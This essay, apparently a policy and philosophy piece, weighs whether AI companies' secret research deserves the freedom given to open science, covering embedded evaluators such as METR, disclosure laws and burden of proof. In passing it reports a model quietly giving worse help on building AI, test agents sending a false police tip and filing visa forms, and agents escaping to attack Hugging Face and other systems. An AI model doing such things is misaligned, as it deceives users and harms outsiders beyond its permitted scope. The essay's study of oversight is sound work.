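In some cases, it is unclear whether a restriction serves safety or commercial interests. Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked requests related to distillation, which means training another model on its answers. At launch, it also gave deliberately worse help with building advanced AI, without telling the user. After developers protested, Anthropic changed this so that the model refuses or passes the request to a weaker one, and tells the user. These limits protect Anthropic from competitors, but someone who fears that rivals will build powerful models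 without safeguards could defend them as safety measures.

The test can give the wrong answer here. Bostrom's reason for keeping methods secret is that a close race leaves no time for precautions. Without competitors there would be no race, so a company acting only on his argument would publish. The test would therefore count the company's actual secrecy as commercial, even though its motive was safety. It might be better to ask whether the company would share the method with an equally careful rival, but nobody can observe the answer to that either.

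Outsiders can look at what the company loses by secrecy. Anthropic gave up sales by not offering Mythos Preview to everyone, and it let Google, a direct competitor, use the model. On the other hand, calling a model too dangerous to sell is remarkably good advertising, and Google is also one of Anthropic's investors. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathises with cynics who call the company's warnings scaremongering for marketing purposes, but accepts that the cautious release was justified. These views are compatible, because a company can profit from a correct warning.

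With a perfect test of motive, we would still learn only whether the company is honest about its reasons. OpenAI may have been sincere about the danger of GPT-2 in 2019, but two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version within months, partly to show that holding back the weights was futile. An honest company can overestimate a danger, as OpenAI perhaps did then, or underestimate one, and its good intentions don't help outsiders find the mistake.

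## Can chosen reviewers replace public criticism?

AI companies increasingly let outsiders check their work for mistakes, but they want to choose the outsiders themselves. They can argue that if publication matters because it attracts criticism, qualified outsiders can supply that criticism by reading the secret material and promising not to reveal it.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it wants to be accountable to the public, but that some evidence about its safety work would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It would therefore show that evidence to independent evaluators, who would publish their "reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

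Using chosen reviewers in place of public criticism is worth considering, since the sixty outside readers in the earlier calculation didn't have to be members of the public. But a critic who notices a flaw also needs someone to listen.

### Longino's four criteria

Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that science becomes objective when scientists criticise one another, even though none of them is free of bias. People use background assumptions to interpret evidence, and they seldom notice an assumption that everyone around them shares, so a critic who doesn't share it has to point it out.

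She thought criticism does this only under four conditions. There must be recognised venues, such as journals and conferences, where people can criticise research. There must be uptake, meaning that a community changes its views over time in response to criticism rather than merely tolerating it. Critics need shared public standards, so that they can appeal to something the other side already accepts. And there must be equality of intellectual authority, so that a view wins because of its arguments and not its defenders' money or power. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she called this equality "tempered", because a community may still give more weight to people who know more.

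Few university departments fully meet all four conditions, so it would be unfair to reject an AI company's arrangement for falling a little short. It matters more where the arrangement falls short, and whether people who fear the research lose anything as a result.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR has had the deepest access so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI, and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company equipment and much the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories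 set in advance. It also decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR has been good at finding errors. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but thought Anthropic's own evidence didn't establish it. The company had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and the revision would be a modest case of uptake.

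The reviewers also noticed a discrepancy that no member of the public could have seen. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

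If a company has promised to treat some level of acceleration as a warning, it matters whether the figure is above or below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months after the date it assessed. That is slow for an early warning, but without METR the public might not have had one at all.

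On the same day, METR published its main finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many capability tests, METR put the speed-up at a factor of 1.9, though anything from 1.5 to 2.8 fell within its 95% confidence interval. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

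A statistician who wanted to argue about which of these analyses is best would have little evidence to work with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

METR may tell the public when Anthropic has made redactions and whether its findings depend on them. This is a safeguard against a company hiding bad news among its trade secrets, but it worked less well in November, when METR could only describe, sometimes vaguely, what readers weren't allowed to see, than it has in other reviews. For an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, METR (2026) read the full text and assessed both the argument and the redactions. In a pilot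 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators could say that, with a few noted exceptions, nothing important to their conclusions was missing.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a company under agreed limits on what they may see and publish.

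Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. It gets a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

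Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

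This rule has a decent rationale, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But it lets the company decide which of its employees' remarks can be used as evidence. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots and complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Staff may still be careful about what they tell METR after the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who says he lost his job over how he communicated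 with it.

Goodfire, by contrast, will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help the company's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests Goodfire is independent, but an auditor probably wouldn't keep a client after discussing a sale to that client.

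An assessor that objects to how it is treated can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's full report also goes to that committee. Transluce therefore has a recognised way to raise criticism that it can't publish, but the committee is part of the organisation being criticised.

The most serious restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. People who fear another escape would most want to hear about unreleased models, but Transluce can warn only OpenAI's board about them.

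### Government testers

Governments choose their own testers, so the company loses the advantage of picking them. A British minister told an MP in a written answer on December 3 that the country's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

Such tests can find errors and get them fixed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that US government testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its users, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. British government testers had sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

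But companies give this access voluntarily, and outsiders often learn about the results from a short passage in the company's own system card. Testing before deployment can also come too late, as Apollo points out, because the company may already have been using the model internally for months. The institute can tell the company and its own ministers that it objects to a release, but it can't forbid it.

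Governments have other powers. The US government, for example, made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But in Longino's terms, a government that issues an unexplained order like this one exercises authority without making an argument that anyone could answer.

### The cryptographers' panel

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an unreleased Claude model on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper gives a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is also dated November, so the panel had presumably seen the work before the public did. The panel concluded that the attack doesn't break the American standards ML-KEM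 and ML-DSA but will probably improve, and that organisations should keep switching to this kind of encryption. On December 3 the American standards agency said it remained confident in its standards.

The panel gave people who run banks and hospitals a quick expert answer to a frightening headline. Who picked its members may matter, but much less than who picks the evaluators inside an AI company, because Anthropic published the papers with computer-checkable proofs. Any cryptographer who thinks the panel is wrong can read the same papers and publish an objection that Anthropic cannot edit or delay. Cryptographers also agree on what it means to break a code, so a critic knows what to show.

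This arrangement comes close to meeting all four of Longino's conditions, but it relies partly on publication. Experts reviewed the mathematics confidentially first, and then the rest of the field could check their work. The confidential review did not cover the safety of the unreleased model that found the attack.

### What the law makes companies publish

Evaluators need a company's invitation, and a company doing something alarming may not invite them. Three recent sets of rules require some openness from every large developer.

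California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers (those with yearly revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. Legislators have since amended it to resemble California's law, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

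The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but it helps companies meet mandatory duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses a systemic risk, but publish less than they report. They are also supposed to let qualified independent evaluators test these models, with some exceptions.

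| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company publishes | Its safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where people need them to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| What it may remove | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken its safeguards |
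| Models used only inside the company | The framework must cover them, and the state receives summaries of the risks | Much the same | Mostly outside the code if the company never puts them on the market |
| Training computation above which the main duties apply | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, though the Commission can add smaller models |

California requires a company to describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. This resembles METR's right to say what is missing, but the company describes its own redactions, so no independent party tells readers whether the missing material matters.

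California's rules on models used only inside the company go further than Europe's, but not as far as the public might want. A developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The state's public records law doesn't cover these summaries, so officials may learn of a danger that residents don't hear about. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify unless the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

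### When the threshold misses the model

Legislators chose training computation as a threshold because a company knows the figure before it tests a model, and because more computation used to be a fair guide to greater capability. Jared Kaplan cast doubt on that guide in December 2026, when he published Anthropic's capability curve. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. He thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, though computing power remains extremely important for research.

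If Kaplan, like California, counts the operations used in later rounds of training as well as the first, most of those models aren't frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would not have had to publish a risk report when it released them. It would still need a safety framework if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but the framework would have to cover only models above the threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a company less willing to do so could build an equally capable model without having to publish anything about it.

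The problem will probably get worse. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a quarter each year. If a model takes 3 × 10^26 operations today, an equally capable one would take 0.75 × 10^26 next year, and the law would no longer cover it even though it would be no safer. Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers most of Kaplan's models, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only legislators can adopt them.

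Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of how much computation Anthropic's models took have typically been too high. Whether a company has to disclose anything can depend on that amount, so outsiders may have assumed that SB 53 applied to a model when it didn't. They couldn't easily have found out, because companies don't have to disclose the figure and rarely do.

### Critics nobody chose

METR's reviews are evidence that invited experts can find errors, including some that nobody else was in a position to find. These experts can also give warning. After METR's November report, politicians on both sides of the Atlantic asked for new rules or more information. That is much of what people who feel endangered want from public criticism, and they got it without anyone publishing a training method.

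Invited experts are less likely to question what their hosts take for granted. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR isn't properly independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. He quotes METR's admission that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

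Gyges seems too pessimistic about METR's honesty, because METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic since he wrote in September. Longino's worry applies even to honest assessors. If they have the same friends and training as the researchers they assess, they may share those researchers' assumptions about which dangers are worth testing for. OpenAI hadn't picked the philosopher and the newsletter writer who questioned its perplexity figures. A company that approves its assessors by name loses such critics, even if everyone it approves is excellent.

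Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners keep most of what they learn confidential, and the public tolerates this because the examiners answer to a government that can order a bank to change or shut it down. METR can publish its conclusions but can't order Anthropic to do anything, so METR's influence depends on persuading people, which is hard with redacted evidence.

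Confidential review also fails to produce knowledge that others can build on, because Anthropic deliberately redacts whatever might help another developer. The redactions may please people who want AI research to slow down, but they also hold back the study of risk. Ajeya Cotra, who has also written for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books in private because accountants agreed long ago, and in public, on how to keep books. If Cotra is right, AI evaluators are still working out their rules and need to argue about real evidence in public to get them right. Six people under a confidentiality agreement can't create Longino's shared standards for a whole field.

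A reviewer also cannot consent to a risk on behalf of everyone exposed to it. METR can tell people that it considers a risk low, but they may want to know how low, or may object to even a small risk that brings them no benefit. The Cambridge residents who reviewed gene splicing in 1976 could speak for their city with some authority because its council had asked them to, whereas METR did its review at Anthropic's request.

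Members of a parliament have a better claim to speak for people at risk. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), saying that the redacted information could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

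In a reply sent the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He granted that commercial sensitivity can be a reason not to publish, but didn't see why it should keep evidence from a committee that has to judge the risks to the country. His argument is stronger, even though the committee would be far less able than METR to assess the technical questions and voters would still have to take its word for what it read. Anthropic already trusts outsiders it has chosen with this material, so it needs to explain why it can't trust elected representatives with it.

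## What can secret research still answer to outsiders who object that it endangers them?

Even if Anthropic gave Liam Byrne METR's full report and then published it, people who think Anthropic's training runs endanger them could still ask the company to stop. Freedom of research doesn't include the freedom to endanger others, and open researchers have to accept this limit too.

### Thoughts and experiments

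Mill defended almost complete freedom of thought and discussion. But he also held that society may use its power to stop people from harming others, and that nobody thinks actions should be as free as opinions. He wrote that a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone for voicing that opinion to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

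An AI company might defend training and testing a model as only calculation, and therefore a form of thought, but that defense was more plausible when models could only produce text for the people testing them. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) describes Anthropic's October 2026 report that its models had sent a false tip to the police and filed visa forms during tests. Whatever the researchers hoped to learn, such a test is an act because it can affect people who have no part in the research, such as the officers who received the tip.

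Hans Jonas argued in 1976 that science in general had lost "the ancient alibi of pure theory", as Coggon recounts in the anthology edited by Giordano and colleagues. Jonas thought that theory and practice had fused, and that scientists now defended their work mainly by its practical benefits. If scientists take credit for the benefits, they must also take the blame for the damage, and so must AI companies that promise cures for diseases.

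In *Freedom and Risk* (1978), Sissela Bok argued that a risk is no less troubling because it comes from science. She thought some research clearly endangers people, some clearly doesn't, and the cases in between need careful judgement, which she didn't want to leave to whoever had the most political clout. In the same issue of *Daedalus*, David Baltimore wrote in *Limiting science* (1978) that molecular biology had grown up in "almost complete permissiveness". Biologists published their work, but Cambridge still halted some of their experiments.

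If Bok is right, openness can never be a sufficient answer to someone who fears for her safety. It may still improve the answer.

### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories plan the same training run, with the same model, computers and precautions. In each, there is a 1% chance that an agent will escape and damage hospitals' computers. The open laboratory publishes its methods and safety test results before it starts, and the closed one publishes nothing. The two runs are equally dangerous to hospitals.

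The public gets more in return for the risk from the open laboratory. Suppose each laboratory's run has an expected harm of 10 units and leads to products worth 8 to the public. The open laboratory's findings are worth another 5, because other researchers can build on them. Its total benefit of 13 exceeds the harm, while the closed laboratory's 8 doesn't. If the expected harm were 5, both runs would be worth the risk, and if it were 20, neither would. Openness changes whether a run is worth the risk only when the harm and benefit are fairly close.

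Even then, the hospital may get none of the benefits. It can reasonably object to a run that does more good than harm overall, just as a homeowner can object to a useful factory that might burn down her house.

Outsiders can also check what the open laboratory says about the danger. They might notice that it tested its agents on a network with no route to the internet, so the real chance of an escape is closer to 5%. If the laboratory then fixes the fault, its run becomes safer than the closed laboratory's. But this check helps only if the laboratory publishes early enough and somebody competent reads the tests. The closed laboratory may be at least as careful, but the hospital has no way to find out.

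Openness can protect researchers from bad objections too. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Physicists answered in a published safety report that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions, often at higher energies, for billions of years without destroying the earth. Any physicist could check the argument. A closed laboratory may have an equally good answer to an equally fanciful objection, but outsiders have to take it on trust.

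### When the open laboratory does the damage

Now suppose the open laboratory also releases its model's weights. Criminals download them, remove the safeguards and use the model to attack the hospital. The closed laboratory doesn't release its weights, and no one uses its model in such an attack. The hospital would have been better off if both laboratories had been closed.

The criminals are mainly to blame. But the philosopher Michael Boylan, writing in the same anthology as Coggon, argues that people share responsibility for results they could reasonably have foreseen. In his example, a drug company secretly dilutes its medicine and a patient dies. If the company's accountant could have worked out what was happening, she can't excuse herself by saying she only kept the books. A laboratory that has tested its own model for hacking ability has even less excuse. When it releases the weights,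 it is handing over a tool, which is closer to acting than to expressing an opinion.

Mistral, a French company that releases its models' weights, defended the practice in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It said its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and warned of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The warning is fair. But customers who can add controls can usually remove them, and a company that releases weights also decides alone what is safe for everyone else and cannot reverse that decision. Mistral is not especially open about how it makes its models, either.

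But a laboratory can normally publish its safety tests and failures, which help the hospital most, without releasing model weights. So although the reversed case is a reason to count a dangerous release against the open laboratory, it gives the closed laboratory no reason to hide its safety record.

### Who has to show what?

The biologist Robert Sinsheimer, in *An Inquiry Into Inquiry*, stated the usual rule about the burden of proof: "any who would restrain inquiry should give full cause." But he doubted whether the rule still suited the times, writing that full freedom of inquiry was easy to champion when knowledge was scant and technology feeble.

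Requiring the hospital to prove the danger seems fair when the laboratory is open, because critics can examine its published tests and say what is wrong with them. The closed laboratory creates the same risk for the same hospital, but only its own staff can find out how large the risk is. If the hospital still has to prove the danger, the laboratory can win any dispute by revealing less. A better rule would require whoever alone holds the evidence about a risk to other people to show that the risk is acceptable.

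An English court reasoned in a similar way in 1863. A barrel of flour had fallen from a warehouse onto a man walking past. He couldn't say how it had happened, and the judges held that he didn't need to. One of them called it "preposterous" to expect him to find witnesses from the warehouse, and thought the owner should have to prove any innocent explanation.

The barrel had already fallen, though, and most people who object to a training run are worried about something that hasn't happened yet. So the comparison supports requiring a company to produce the evidence once an objector has given a reason to think a danger is plausible, but not in response to every fear.

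Under this argument, the company has to produce the evidence because nobody else can, not because its secrecy is a sign of guilt. Secrecy is weak evidence of danger when most safe laboratories are secretive too. Suppose that half of all laboratories are dangerous, and that 60% of the safe ones publish their tests but only 10% of the dangerous ones do. A laboratory that publishes nothing then has about a 69% chance of being dangerous. If fear of competitors cuts the share of safe laboratories that publish to 20%, the chance falls to about 53%, barely above the original 50%.

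In some cases the company doesn't have the evidence either. Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that as our power grows, we have a duty to know the consequences of our actions, and that this knowledge must match the scale of those actions. Daniel Callahan, who directed the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, told an American scientific forum in 1977 that scientists must disclose what they don't know as well as what they know. A company that doesn't know whether its agents can escape should at least say so to the people those agents might reach.

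### Could outsiders object to anything?

Under such a rule, an objection alone does not halt a company's research. If it did, anyone could stop the work with a baseless complaint, and companies would be right to worry. The objector has to give a reason first, and a weak reason calls for only a short answer.

Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss people who fear its research as cranks. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the company prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An outsider who repeats that warning has given a plausible reason for objecting.

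A better reply is that nobody can prove research is safe. In 1975 the philosopher Robert Hoffman rejected the view that scientists may claim freedom of inquiry only if their discoveries don't harm people. *The Moral Responsibility of the Scientist*, an answer to Hoffman in the journal *Philosophy*, defends that condition but concedes that nobody can be certain of an inquiry's outcome beforehand. Even to show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in a million uses, a company would need about three million trials without a failure.

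A rule requiring companies to prove that nothing could go wrong would end most research, including open research. People accept medicines and bridges without such proof, but they ask for evidence good enough for the stakes. Henning's *Wissenschaftsfreiheit, Moralische Kritik und die Kosten des Irrtums* gives this standard a philosophical basis, the view that how much evidence a claim needs depends partly on what happens if it is wrong. A few hundred trials may be enough to show that a model recommends decent films, but they aren't enough to show that it won't attack a hospital.

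Even inspectors who have seen everything may be unable to say whether the risk is acceptable. In that case, Jonas's argument suggests that the company should wait. The company can answer that waiting also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug the model might have helped to find. I don't think the burden-of-proof argument alone can settle whether the company should wait. It supports inspection much better than a ban, because an inspection may provide the missing knowledge and does the patients very little harm.

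### Does ordinary law already deal with the risk?

A company may also say that it needs no special scrutiny because anyone it harms can sue. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco to try to block their development of AI models before the worst happens, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

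The groups rely on California's law against unfair competition. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database, tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia. They also quote the companies' leaders at length, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly".

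These quotations are some evidence of a general danger, but they are very little evidence about any particular training run. A company that had never warned anyone would also have given the groups less to quote. If the case goes ahead, the groups may be able to demand internal documents. Ordinary law would then have produced some of the evidence that outsiders lack, though a lawsuit is a slow way to get it.

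Compensation is also inadequate when an accident causes more damage than the company can pay for. The groups point out that Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI accident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Suppose that a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost other people $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. A $20 billion precaution that removed the risk would prevent far more damage than it cost, but shareholders would pay twice what they expected to lose without it. In the worst accidents there might be nobody left to sue, and even where a lawsuit is possible, the threat of one gives the company far too little reason to be careful.

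"Ordinary law" includes lawsuits, but it also requires chemical plants to get permits and lets officials inspect aircraft factories before anyone gets hurt. If a company means that AI laboratories should have to follow similar rules, it agrees with many of the people who object.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say the company warns that recursively self-improving AI (systems that do the work of building better systems) could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". In the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They include the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan and Thomas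 Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports three more specific charges from the center: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Outsiders can check these charges against public documents, but whether Anthropic is reckless depends much more on what happens inside the company.

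The signatories ask people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power. They don't ask to see its safety tests, send in inspectors or stop a training run, so it is unclear what would satisfy them short of the company giving up the race. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters made a clearer demand outside its headquarters the next day, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's public defence was more general than the charges and didn't explain why it dropped its commitments to pause. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Anthropic is claiming that the world is safer with it competing to build AI, rather than appealing to freedom of research. That claim would be an excellent answer to the outsiders' objection if it were true.

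The public can check part of that claim. OpenAI accepted embedded assessors within months of METR's arrival at Anthropic, so companies seem to copy each other's good practices. But Axios reported in July that they were retreating from their safety pledges. The claim that Anthropic builds AI carefully is harder to assess, because the company redacted so much of METR's evidence.

Boylan discusses a similar defence from a scientist who joins a project to build a terrible weapon. The scientist expects less scrupulous people to take his place if he refuses, and he hopes to prevent the worst from inside. Boylan admits that this may sometimes be the only way. But if the scientist fails, he has helped to build the weapon, and the people trying to stop the project from outside have had to work without his help. Anthropic wants to influence its competitors, not sabotage them, but it runs the same risk.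 The public can't tell whether the plan is working when it sees only what the company chooses to show.

Anthropic has described the dangers at length to potential investors. Its filing for the share sale lists 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the filing came weeks after Amodei had argued for slowing the development of the most advanced models. American law requires companies to warn investors about financial risks. Apart from the summaries required by laws like California's, people who may die in an accident that causes those financial losses have to rely on the warnings written for investors.

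### Everything, nothing or a share

People who think the full presumption in favour of open research also covers secret research can make a good case. They can borrow Gärditz's argument that researchers need protection before they know whether they have anything to publish. If officials could demand disclosure in return for freedom, they might use that power to harass a laboratory they disliked. On this view, it is safer to make the government meet the same strict test before it restricts any research, secret or open.

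Gärditz doesn't extend his argument to purely internal work, though, and objectors will find it harder to meet the same test when they can't see the research. Wilholt concluded in 2010 that an appeal to scientific freedom should begin a public debate about the ends and means of science, and never end one. If a company could claim that freedom while keeping the facts to itself, it would come close to ending the debate.

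The opposite position is that secret research has no claim to the freedom granted to open science. Defenders of this view see that freedom as a bargain in which society gives up some control and gets knowledge and criticism in return, so a company that keeps its findings secret has broken the bargain. This rule is easy to apply, and it is milder than it sounds because the company still has the same liberty as any other business.

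However, it treats very different companies alike. A company that publishes its methods, tests and failures but withholds a single unpatched software flaw would have no more protection than one that publishes nothing. A company with one secret it must keep would therefore gain no protection by publishing its next safety test.

The remaining possibility is to protect research in proportion to what the company discloses, so that every useful disclosure earns some protection. A company can publish part of its research and so provide part of the benefit that justifies protecting it. The danger is that companies would disclose whatever they least mind revealing. OpenAI, for example, might cite its 722 mathematics manuscripts when someone asks to inspect its agents.

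To prevent this, the protection should cover only the work that the company has opened to criticism. The manuscripts would earn a strong presumption for OpenAI's mathematics and none for the unreleased model that produced it. For a training run, the scale might look like this:

| What the company publishes about the run | What objectors must show before the state restricts it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plausible danger |
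| Its safety tests and failures | A plausible danger that the tests don't already answer |
| Its methods as well | A grave and specific danger that no milder measure would deal with |

Someone would have to judge how much a company had disclosed, and companies would argue about it. But the outsiders' objection makes the judgement easier. If they fear that AI agents will escape, the judge can ask what an expert would need to know to assess that fear, and whether the company has published it.

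This seems the best position, though it is imperfect. A company that keeps a secret because publishing it would be dangerous gets less protection than one whose findings happen to be harmless. The company with the dangerous secret can still show it to inspectors, whose report may persuade people that the work is safe. It would then have answered the objection with evidence and would not need to appeal to research freedom.

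### Property and enterprise

A company that publishes nothing still owns its computers and may run a lawful business, because neither right depends on publishing. The company can ask the government to pay for any property it takes, to apply the same rules to competitors, and to explain why a training run needs a permit. It can also ask inspectors to keep its methods from rivals.

These claims are worth a lot of money, and courts take them seriously. But owners have long had to follow safety rules. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, the US Congress passed a law requiring companies to tell local emergency planners and fire departments about the hazardous chemicals they store. A company may withhold a chemical's exact identity from the public as a trade secret, but must reveal it to a doctor who needs it to treat a patient.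 An AI company could keep its training methods secret on similar terms, but would have to tell a hospital how its agents had got into other people's computers.
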